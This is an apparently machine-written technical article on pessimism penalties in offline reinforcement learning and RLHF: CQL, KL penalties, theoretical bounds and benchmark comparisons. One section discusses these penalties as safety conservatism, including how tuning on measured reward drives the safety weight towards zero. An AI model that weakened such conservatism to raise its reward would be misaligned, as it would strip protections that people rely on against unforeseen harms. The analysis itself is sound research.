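# The performance cost of pessimism penalties in AI agents, and the pressure to relax them

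## What a pessimism penalty does

A pessimism penalty is an amount that a learning program subtracts from its estimate of how good an action is. The less data the program has about the action, the more it subtracts. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by collecting rewards. Engineers use such penalties mostly when an agent has to learn from old records and cannot experiment, and developers of language models such as ChatGPT have used a similar penalty. More broadly, the term covers any penalty that discourages an agent from taking actions its data doesn't cover, or from departing from a way of acting that people already trust.

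The penalty keeps an agent from choosing actions that look good only because of chance results in its data. Some AI safety researchers hope that a similar method could stop a powerful agent from trying things that nobody has tested. But the penalty also steers the agent away from good actions that are rare in its data, which can reduce performance. A company that competes on performance therefore has a reason to weaken it. How much performance the agent loses, and whether commercial developers would keep accepting that loss, depends on how the penalty works.

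### Learning from a fixed record

Steier (2025) describes the basic loop in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent observes a state, such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs, and selects an action, such as a motor command or a treatment. It then receives a numerical reward, and the state changes. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and the aim is to find one that collects as much reward as possible.

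Since an action can pay off much later, the immediate reward is a poor guide. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define the Q-value of an action as the total future reward to expect from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

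Here s is the state, a is the action, π is the policy, and r is the reward at each step. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If its Q-values are accurate, an agent can improve its policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

An agent can learn Q-values online, by trying actions and observing the results, but this is often too dangerous or expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm that has inherited ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results. The behaviour policy is the way of acting that produced the record. An action is out-of-distribution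 in a given state if the record rarely or never contains it in that state.

The agent has only estimates of how well each action works, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose twenty actions each succeed 30% of the time, and the agent has four recorded trials of each. The chance that at least one action shows three or more successes is about 83%. When that happens, an agent that picks the action with the best record expects a success rate of at least 75% and gets 30%. Thousands of trials per action would almost never produce such a fluke, so the overestimates that lead the agent to pick an action come mostly from actions with few trials.

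Tasks with many steps make this worse. A common method sets the Q-value of an action to the reward it earned plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. If that estimate is too high by chance, the error spreads to the state before, and then to the one before that. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an online agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action and observing its true value. An offline agent can't, and its training keeps pulling it towards actions with wrongly high Q-values because those look best.

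Rawat simulated how bad this can get. A retailer has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock and chooses one of ten prices each period. Several methods learned from 500 recorded selling seasons. A plain method without pessimism earned 24.7% of what the best possible pricing rule earns, while Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, earned 92.6%. Not all of that gap is due to pessimism, because Rawat deliberately ran the plain method without a stabilising device that the pessimistic one had. A program that only copied the recorded prices beat both, at 96.8%, because the records came from a seller who already priced well.

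### The general form, and two actions

The remedy is to mark down each estimate according to how little evidence supports it:

penalised value = estimate − λ × uncertainty

The penalty weight λ sets how strongly the markdown counts. At λ = 0, the agent picks the option with the highest estimate. As λ grows, its choice depends more on how well the data covers an option and less on how good the option looks. The penalised estimate works like a lower confidence bound in statistics, and *UNIQ* (2026), a method for tuning this kind of conservatism, makes the connection explicit. Online agents often use the same term with the sign reversed, adding a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. Jiang and Xie describe the contrast as one between leaving the current data and staying within it.

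Suppose a log covers two actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The log holds 10,000 trials of action A, with a mean reward of 0.60, and four trials of action B, with three successes and a mean of 0.75. Let the penalty be λ/√n, where λ is the penalty's weight and n is the number of trials. The square root matches the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, in which the bound on sampling error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The penalty then lowers A's estimated reward by λ/100 and B's by λ/2.

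| Penalty weight λ | Penalised value of A | Penalised value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.597 | 0.60 | B, barely |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.25 | A |

The switch comes at λ ≈ 0.31, where 0.60 − λ/100 equals 0.75 − λ/2, although A and B themselves do not change.

Whether the switch is wise depends on B's true mean. If it is 0.75, the cautious agent loses 0.15 on every decision. If it is 0.30, the agent gains 0.30 on every decision. The four trials fit a mean of 0.75 better, since an action with that mean yields exactly three successes in four trials about 42% of the time, compared with about 8% for an action with a mean of 0.30. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should therefore take B, but someone who thought that only one in five rarely tried actions is any good should stay with A. The log can't be used to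 determine which of these initial beliefs is right.

An online agent could find out whether B is better than A by trying B a hundred more times. If B turned out to be worse, the agent would lose 30 points of reward on average. If B's mean held at 0.75, its penalty at λ = 1 would fall to about 0.10 and the agent would switch to B. An offline agent can't run these trials. An online agent that keeps following the penalised rule at λ = 1 won't run them either, because it always chooses A, so the count for B stays at four and the penalty never shrinks.

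### Three families of penalty

Counting trials works for two actions in a table but not for a robot that never meets exactly the same state twice, so practical methods need another measure of how far to trust an estimate. Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, observe that the ideal penalty would equal the estimation error itself. Nobody knows that error in advance (if they did, they could correct the estimate), so every penalty in use is a proxy for it.

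The most literal approach estimates the uncertainty and subtracts it from the reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a model of the environment on the recorded data and let the agent practise inside that model. The model is inaccurate far from the data, and an unprotected agent would learn to exploit its errors. To prevent this, they replace each reward r in the model with r − λu, where u is an estimate of the model's error. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised total is a lower bound on the reward the policy would get in the real environment. In their implementation, u comes from the variance that the model itself predicts, which is not guaranteed to be as large as the true error. The agent can still take a few risky steps if they lead to enough reward, then return to situations the data covers. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World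 Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the approach to train policies for real robots.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, skips the uncertainty estimate. Kumar and colleagues instead change what the Q-function (the network that outputs Q-values) has to minimise during training. The most common version of their objective is

$$\min_{Q}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi_k}\hat Q^{k}(s,a)\big)^{2}\Big]$$

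where 𝒟 is the dataset. It is easiest to read from the right:

- The squared term is ordinary learning. The expression with the calligraphic B is the target, meaning the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and the term pulls each Q-value towards it.
- The logarithm of summed exponentials is a soft maximum, a number close to the highest Q-value in the state. Minimising it pushes down hardest on whichever actions currently look best.
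- The term with the minus sign is the average Q-value of the actions that the behaviour policy took (the hat marks an estimate of that policy from the data). Because of the minus sign, minimising the whole raises those values.
- The penalty weight α sets how much this pushing and pulling counts against ordinary learning.

If the Q-function is a plain table with one free entry per state and action, a line of calculus shows that the Q-value settles at the target minus α(μ/π̂ − 1), where μ is the share of choices that the current Q-values would give to an action and π̂ is the action's share of the data in that state. Goo and Niekum list the same penalty term for CQL. It lowers the Q-value by 11α for an action that the agent would choose 60% of the time but that makes up 5% of the data, and raises it by 0.8α for an action that the agent would choose 10% of the time but that makes up half the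 data.

That formula uses only shares, so ten records in a hundred draw the same penalty as ten thousand in a hundred thousand, although the larger number supports a far better estimate. Kumar and colleagues' theory accounts for the amount of data through α. The α needed for their guarantee falls as data accumulate, and with unlimited data it can be extremely small. The guarantee is narrower than the method's name suggests, because it says only that, with a large enough α, the learned Q-values averaged over the policy's own choices do not exceed the policy's true value. Individual Q-values can still be too high, especially those of common actions, which the objective raises.

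A KL penalty takes a different route and charges the agent for moving away from a reference policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. In the form that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives for language-model training, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

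U is the reward, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the penalty weight. The solution is the reference policy reweighted towards outputs with higher reward. Because of the logarithm, the penalty for making an output more likely is larger if the output is rare under the reference policy. If training raises an output's probability from one in four to one in two, the output adds about 0.35 to the sum. If training raises it from one in a thousand to one in two, the output adds about 3.1. The penalty is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to an output that the reference policy would never produce.

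In offline learning, the reference is usually the behaviour policy. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two places to apply the penalty, either in the Q-values or only in policy training. For language models, the reference is typically the model before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a KL penalty of this kind the most popular way to restrain such training, used in most implementations as of 2026. The reason for the penalty is similar to the one for offline agents. The reward comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and that network was trained on only certain kinds of text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application, uses the penalty partly to keep the trained model from producing summaries unlike those in the reward model's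 training data.

Distance from a reference policy is only a rough proxy for error. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without the KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the penalty helped a great deal. With a pessimistic reward model, a policy trained without the penalty performed well despite being far from the reference. A strict KL penalty would have ruled out that policy because of its distance, even though it performed well.

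These methods differ but are closely related. Goo and Niekum prove that, in one standard training scheme, subtracting a penalty from the Q-values is equivalent to adding a KL penalty that pulls the learned policy towards one favouring the actions with the smallest penalties. This equivalence is a good reason to discuss the methods under one name.

### Correcting errors and preventing harm

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the same mathematics to address a different worry. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the premise that in a complex environment nobody can list every bad outcome in order to forbid it. Many of the disasters missing from such a list have never happened before, so a penalty on novelty covers them without naming them. Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent plans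 for the worst case among the world-models it finds plausible, and they write that the purpose of pessimism is "to discourage novelty". *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) draws on law and ethics to reach a similar rule, that an AI system should prefer solutions that people have already used and approved or that it can confidently judge permissible. Pessimism is one way to get it to do so.

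The KL penalty can be read the same way. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) took the title of their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, from the principle behind it. If a trusted policy almost never does something terrible, an agent that has to stay close to that policy will almost never do it either. They grant that this forgoes the best policies and limits what reinforcement learning can gain, but they call it a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic ones. They spend most of the paper arguing that the protection weakens when the reference policy is only a learned imitation of the trusted one. Novelty is also an imperfect sign of danger, since many untested actions are harmless and some familiar ones regularly do damage.

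The same penalty term can serve two purposes. It can correct estimation error, in which case it is meant to raise the reward the agent actually collects and should shrink as data come in. It can also prevent harm, and may then be worth having even though it lowers the reward.

Some penalties serve only the second purpose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews a line of work that penalises agents for irreversible or large-scale changes to their surroundings. One method in that line, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The penalty can apply even when the agent knows exactly what a drastic action will do. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a written specification for a language model's behaviour that puts the same attitude into words. Where consequences may be irreversible, the model should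 accept "a worse expected outcome in exchange for a reduction in variance", on the grounds that people can usually come back to a missed opportunity but cannot undo a catastrophe.

The two-action example shows how the purposes differ if B also has 10,000 trials and its mean is still 0.75. At λ = 1, its penalty drops to 0.01 and the agent takes B, which is right if the only concern was a lucky streak. But if one use of B in 50,000 wrecks something the reward leaves out, the log will most likely contain no such case, and if it does contain one, the recorded reward will look normal. The extra trials shrink the penalty without reducing this danger.

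How the weight can be chosen also depends on the penalty's purpose. An engineer who wants to correct errors can train with several values of λ, measure the reward each policy earns in use, and keep the best. If the penalty is meant to prevent a harm that the reward omits, the same search will select too small a weight, quite possibly zero, because the measured reward reflects the reward lost to the penalty but not the harm prevented.

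## How strong pessimism keeps an agent close to its data

The reward an agent loses through pessimism is easiest to analyse when the penalty is just large enough to cover the error in each estimate. Most practical methods use cruder penalties, which can make the agent lose more reward.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it does four things:

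1. It estimates from the data what each action is worth in each state, counting the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, which it has already computed.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) that reflects how uncertain that estimate is.
3. It raises negative results to zero. It also caps results at H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can yield.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest result and stores that result as the value of the state.

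The penalty has to meet one condition. With high probability, it must be at least as large as the error in the estimate, for every state, action and step at once. If it is, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The left side is the reward the agent loses by following its learned policy π̂ instead of the best policy π*. The right side is twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take.

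A single decision shows where the factor of 2 comes from. The agent chooses the action with the highest penalised value. Because the penalty covers the error, that action's true value is at least its penalised value. It is therefore also at least the best action's penalised value. The best action's penalised value is below its true value by at most twice its penalty, because the estimate may be too low by up to the penalty, and the agent then subtracts the penalty as well. So the agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, regardless of the penalties on the other actions.

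Suppose the best path has three steps and a penalty of 1/√n is large enough. Here, n is the number of times the data record an action in its state. If the data contain 10,000 records of each of the first two steps but only four of the last, the loss can be as high as 2 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.5) = 1.04, out of a possible total reward of 3. With 400 records of the last step, the maximum loss drops to 0.14. A million extra records of actions off this path would not change either result.

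At the other extreme, the data may lack some step on the best path. In the simplest version of the algorithm, which keeps a table of states and actions, the estimate for an unrecorded action is zero and stays zero after the penalty and the cut-off. The agent will choose any action with a positive penalised value over the unrecorded one, however good the unrecorded one is.

The agent can still compete with policies that the data cover. The argument about a single decision also holds if we replace the best action with any other, so the agent never falls far behind an action with a small penalty. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for large problems, where the agent has to generalise across states. Their agent does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover adequately, and the guarantee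 weakens as coverage gets worse.

Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) measure coverage in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*. Their learner chooses an action in every round but sees only the reward of an action that a fixed behaviour policy chose. For a rival who always takes the same action, they define the coverage ratio as 1 divided by the share of rounds in which the behaviour policy takes that action. With the learning rate tuned to this ratio, their limit on how far the learner can fall behind the rival grows with the ratio's square root. If the behaviour policy takes the action half the time, the ratio is 2. If it takes the action once in a thousand rounds, the ratio is 1,000 and the limit is about 22 times as high. If it never takes the action, the ratio is infinite and more rounds won't help.

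Jin and colleagues also show that some of this loss is unavoidable. They trace the losses of offline methods to two main causes. One is chance, when an action with little data happens to look good, and a valid penalty removes this source of loss. The other is a lack of information about the best path. They prove that for any algorithm, there is a task and a dataset on which the ratio of the loss to the uncertainty along the best path averages at least some fixed constant. Their upper and lower limits on the loss differ by a factor that grows with the length of the task and the number of features that describe it. Up to that factor, no offline algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage.

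### Paying for overestimates or for underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, start from a more general problem, which is choosing whichever option has the highest estimated value. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimated value. Let x* be the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

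$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\min_{x}\Big(\big[f(x^*)-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-\hat f(x)\big]\Big)+\max_{x}\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)$$

A single large overestimate can lead the agent to a bad choice, because the maximum is small only if no option's estimate is much too high. Underestimates do serious harm only if they affect every good option, because the minimum is small as long as one good option's estimate is not much too low.

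Pessimism exploits this asymmetry by accepting more underestimates in return for fewer overestimates. Buckman and colleagues apply the formula to policies, writing u(π) for the uncertainty about the value of policy π. With a penalty weight λ between 0 (no pessimism) and 1 (full pessimism), they prove with high probability that

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\Big(\text{shortfall}(\pi)+(1+\lambda)\,u(\pi)\Big)+(1-\lambda)\max_{\pi}u(\pi)$$

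where the shortfall is how much worse π is than the best policy. Suppose an optimal policy has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the least-known policy an uncertainty of 1. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the limit on the loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. If the data say so little about good policies that the optimal one has an uncertainty of 0.9, the limit falls only from 1.9 to 1.8.

Buckman and colleagues write that the best λ generally lies between the extremes, but that doesn't follow from this formula. The limit never rises as λ grows, because no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one. The formula covers worst cases, so the argument for milder pessimism has to be based on how agents perform on particular problems.

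Their example of the danger of overestimates has 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one record each. At least one of those 999 records almost certainly shows a success, which gives that action a perfect average. An agent that trusts averages will take such an action and succeed only 1% of the time, while a pessimistic agent will take the first action.

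In the opposite case, the first action succeeds half the time, again with 10,000 records, and each of the others succeeds 90% of the time, with one record each. The agent that trusts averages now picks an action whose one recorded attempt succeeded, and it succeeds 90% of the time. With a penalty of 1/√n, the pessimistic agent values that action at 1 − 1 = 0 and the first action at 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49. It therefore stays with the first action, and its success rate is 40 percentage points lower.

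Buckman and colleagues argue that the first case is closer to real problems. In most tasks, they say, there are an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and only a few good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. An overestimated policy is therefore likely to be a bad one. The claim is plausible for robots and games, where random behaviour usually fails, but it is an assumption about the task, not a result.

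Their experiments show both kinds of loss. They trained agents on four simplified Atari games with 500,000 recorded steps each, and varied the behaviour policy from near-optimal to random. Without pessimism, agents did well when the records came from random exploration and poorly when they came from a near-optimal player, who leaves most actions untried. Pessimistic agents copied the near-optimal player successfully and improved somewhat on more exploratory data. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation, while the agent without pessimism came close to optimal play on moderately random data.

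The pessimistic agents in the Atari games used a penalty on distance from the behaviour policy, because Buckman and colleagues knew of no usable way to compute uncertainty for neural networks. Unlike a penalty based on uncertainty, which fades as records accumulate, a fixed penalty on distance remains even when the data describe the environment perfectly. In theory, the agent may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues include Conservative Q-learning (CQL) among the methods that penalise distance.

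### How Conservative Q-learning overshoots

A penalty does harm when it lowers the values of good options more than those of bad ones, and CQL can do this even to options that the data describe well. Lowering every value equally is harmless. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the same large number from the value of every policy does not change their ranking or the agent's choice.

This is because CQL's penalty depends on each action's share of the data, not on the number of records. Suppose a state has two actions and unlimited data, so there is no estimation error to guard against. The good action is worth 1 and makes up 10% of the records, while the common action is worth 0 and makes up the other 90%. With a penalty weight α of 0.1, CQL's formula gives the good action a Q-value of about 0.49 and the common one about 0.06, so the agent picks the good action. With α = 1, the values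 are about −0.77 and 0.20, and the agent picks the worse one. The choice switches at α ≈ 0.23. Under Kumar and colleagues' theory, α could shrink towards zero here, but an engineer who keeps it fixed doesn't get that correction.

The error grows as the agent moves away from the behaviour policy. As Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out, when there is no estimation error CQL undervalues a state in proportion to

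$$\sum_{a}\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

where π is the learned policy and π_β is the behaviour policy. If the agent simply copies the behaviour policy, the sum is zero. If it always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time, the sum is 1. For an action that the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time, it is 9, and for one at 1% it is 99. These amounts, multiplied by α, also add up over later steps. If the same gap recurs in every state and the discount factor is 0.99, the total is 100 times the gap in one state.

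This matters most when good behaviour is rare in the data. Zhang and colleagues mixed records from an expert policy with records of random behaviour, a million in total, for two simulated robots. CQL learned worse policies as they raised the random share from 50% to 90%. Part of the drop may be due to the smaller number of expert records, which fell from 500,000 to 100,000. But Buckman and colleagues' theory predicts that an agent with a true uncertainty penalty would still perform well with such a mixture, because adding random records does not make the expert ones less informative.

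Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* that CQL also penalises values both inside and outside the data, however near or distant the action, although neural networks tend to be reliable for actions close to recorded ones and unreliable only further away. A robot that has records of turning a joint by 10 and by 12 degrees can probably judge 11 degrees too. Their method therefore penalises only actions beyond a set distance from the recorded ones. They prove, for a simplified class of problems, that it can give values at least as high as CQL's without exceeding the true ones. Their proof that it does not inflate the values of individual actions assumes that the network's errors near the data are small.

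According to Xie and colleagues, methods like pessimistic value iteration are also more pessimistic than necessary because they use a low estimate for every state and action separately. They warn that too much pessimism can be "equally damaging", since it could keep an agent from finding good policies. Instead, they consider all the value functions that fit the data reasonably well and, for each policy, use the one that gives the lowest value at the starting state. This makes the agent pessimistic about each plan as a whole. When d features describe the problem linearly and the set of actions is small, this approach reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of about d compared with Jin and colleagues' method. The basic version takes too much computation to use, but Xie and colleagues also give a practical version with slightly weaker guarantees.

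### Scores for a milder method

The best-documented comparison between CQL and a milder method is in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lyu, Ma and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to give untested actions very low values, as long as none of them looks better than the best recorded action. Their method, MCQ, trains a second network to imitate the behaviour policy, draws ten actions from it, and takes the highest of their Q-values. It then trains the Q-function to give that value to actions that the current policy proposes. The values of untested actions can thus stay close to those of good recorded actions, instead of dropping sharply at the edge of the data.

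Lyu and colleagues tested MCQ on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The robots run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-replay" data are the varied experience such a policy collected while learning. The table averages scores over the three robots and includes plain imitation and soft actor-critic, a standard online method with no penalty for leaving the data.

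| Source of the data | Imitation | No penalty | CQL | MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 13.5 | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 56.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 77.9 |
| Medium-replay | 24.8 | 2.6 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 62.7 | 10.3 | 96.4 | 104.3 |
| Expert | 102.1 | 0.2 | 100.4 | 104.9 |

MCQ scored higher than CQL on every type of data. The gap was about 20 points on medium data and 16 on random data, but less than 5 on expert data, where there is little left to improve. The method without a penalty did slightly better than CQL on random data, mostly because of one robot, but its scores collapsed almost everywhere else, which is why nobody proposes dropping pessimism altogether.

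Milder pessimism probably accounts for only part of this gap. Lyu and colleagues tuned MCQ's weight for individual tasks but ran CQL from its official code. They also used only four training runs per task, and CQL's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points on Hopper's medium data, for example. Still, MCQ led CQL on 13 of the 15 datasets, and the pattern across data types fits the theory that a strict penalty should reduce performance most when the behaviour policy is far from the best one.

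More recent work does not settle whether this gap persists. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, use the same three robots and much of the same data but test neither CQL nor MCQ. They study the related question of how far a policy can move from the data before its performance collapses.

### Doing better than the data

An agent can stay close to its data without copying it. In the table, CQL scored 72.0 on medium-replay data, while imitation scored only 24.8. One explanation is that offline methods can join good parts of different recorded runs, which researchers call stitching.

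Suppose a log holds 100 runs along each of two routes that pass through the same junction. The first route has a good first leg worth 5 and a bad second leg worth 0. The second has a bad first leg worth 0 and a good second leg worth 5. Every run earns 5, and an agent that copies the log also earns 5 on average. An offline agent that works backwards finds that the good second leg is worth 5 at the junction, so taking the good first leg is worth 5 + 5 = 10. A penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of runs on a leg, takes 0.1 off each leg. The route that joins the two good legs is then worth 9.8 and each recorded route is worth 4.8, so the agent takes the joined route, even though no run in the log followed it from start to finish.

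Jin and colleagues' result allows for this, because it depends on how often the data contain each step of the best path, even if no single run contains them all. They note that a pessimistic agent can therefore outperform the policy that produced its data, even if that policy mostly took poor actions.

But joining only rearranges steps that are already in the log. If the two routes never met, the agent would have nothing to join. It would also never find a second leg worth 8 that no run had tried. The table suggests how much the benefit of joining depends on varied data. On medium data, which come from a single partly trained policy, CQL beat imitation by less than 2 points. On expert data, it did slightly worse than imitation. MCQ beat imitation by about 22 points on the medium data, which suggests that the data could support improvements that CQL missed.

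A theoretical result also raises doubt about whether pessimism deserves special status. Gabbianelli and colleagues describe an analysis by Xiao and colleagues (2021) that compared decision rules by their loss on the worst possible problem. Pessimism is one of many rules that are equally good by that standard. It stands out only if the comparison accounts for how hard it is to estimate the value of the best policy in each problem.

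The two versions of the 1,000-action example help explain this. An agent that trusts averages does badly when the poorly recorded actions are bad, and a pessimistic agent does badly when they are good. If each rule is judged only by its worst problem, both have large losses. Jin and colleagues judge pessimism more favourably because they divide the loss by the uncertainty along the best path. On that measure, a rule has to do well whenever the data cover the best path well, but may do badly when they don't. The two results are therefore compatible, but they show that the case for pessimism depends on expecting the data to contain good behaviour. That expectation is reasonable for records of skilled doctors or drivers, and much less reasonable for records of random exploration.

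### Moving away in several small steps

Choi and colleagues start from TD3+BC, a simple offline method that trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values and penalises their squared distance from recorded actions. They describe the penalty's strength with a number T, which equals 1/(2λ) when the Q-values have a standard scale, where λ is the penalty weight. A larger T means a weaker penalty, which lets the policy move further from the data.

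They ask whether it's better to make the whole move at once or to split it up. In the split version, they train a chain of K policies. The first stays close to the recorded actions, and each later policy stays close to the one before it. Each step gets an equal share of the total, T/K, and they deploy only the last policy.

Splitting one step into several can produce results that no choice of penalty weight would produce in a single step. Choi and colleagues give a two-coordinate example in which an optimiser starts at (1, 1) and minimises ½(x² + 2y²) plus a penalty for distance from its starting point. Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9), while a single step large enough to reach x = 1/4 ends at (1/4, 1/7). The second step penalises distance from a new point, so it can move further in directions that the first penalty restricted.

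They then trained policies on nine D4RL datasets, covering the medium, medium-replay and expert data for each of the three robots. They tried 18 values of T from 0.05 to 40, with four training runs for each setting. The table compares a single step with a chain of four. A "collapse" is a combination of dataset and T with an average score below 20.

| Range of T | One step, mean score | Four steps, mean score | One step, collapses | Four steps, collapses |
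|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

With a single step, the average score peaked at T = 1.5, a penalty weight of about 0.33. With four steps, it peaked at T = 4, stayed within 10% of that peak up to T = 10, and fell out of that range at T = 12. At the four-step peak, each step has a penalty weight of 0.5, which is stricter than the best single step, but the four steps together allow more total movement. Very strict penalties also reduce reward somewhat. At T = 0.1, the single-step method averaged 62.6, and adding a second step of the same size raised the average to 67.9.

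The gain may come from how the chain trains its Q-values rather than from the repeated change of reference point. The first policy in a chain supplies the actions used to train the Q-values. It is closer to the data than a single-step policy with the same T, so value learning relies less on guesses about untested actions. To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues tested a version that kept every later policy close to the first policy instead of to its immediate predecessor. The two versions did about equally well on average, but the original chain scored 24.9 points higher on Hopper's medium data and 32.8 points lower on HalfCheetah's expert data.

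This suggests that an agent can lose less performance to pessimism without dropping it, by being strict while it learns values and more lenient in the policy it finally uses. In the four-step chains, the final policy's actions were typically about 1.4 times as far from the recorded actions as the first policy's were. For T between 2.5 and 10, the final policy also scored about 9 points higher than the first, although the uncertainty range for that difference was −5 to 24.

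An engineer who chooses T sensibly would gain less from splitting the move than the large gap in the middle row of the table suggests. Choi and colleagues picked the best T for each method on two of the robots and then tested it on the third. With T chosen this way, the four-step chains averaged 78.4 and the single-step method 74.8, and the chains did worse on HalfCheetah. Splitting the move helps mainly because a badly chosen T then does less damage.

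The safe distance also depends on the data and the learning method. Choi and colleagues repeated the test with implicit Q-learning, which learns its values only from recorded actions. In one version of that test, longer chains helped on Hopper's medium-replay data at around T = 2.5. On the expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, single-step policies still scored well at T = 1.5, while longer chains collapsed.

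## An idealised pessimistic agent and the price of its safety guarantee

Measured reward can't show whether pessimism has prevented a harm that the reward leaves out, so some researchers have looked for proofs instead. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent comes with such a proof, which covers even harms nobody has thought to describe.

The agent is an idealisation. It weighs so many possible explanations of its surroundings that no computer could run it, except with a very simple set of explanations. The design still helps show what pessimism could achieve, and how much performance it would sacrifice, if computing power were unlimited.

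### How the agent decides

The agent lives one continuous life, without resets, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It holds beliefs about a list of world-models, which may be infinite. Each world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. At each step, the agent does four things:

1. It updates its beliefs. Every world-model starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, the agent multiplies a model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights.
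2. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order of weight until they hold more than a chosen share of the total. This share is the pessimism level.
3. It calculates the future reward of each possible policy under each of the models it has kept. The lowest of these figures is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent selects the policy for which it is highest.
4. It either follows that policy or lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe.

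The third step amounts to

$$\pi_{\text{pess}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where 𝓜ₜ is the set of models the agent has kept at time t. V is the discounted future reward of policy π under model ν, on a scale from 0 to 1.

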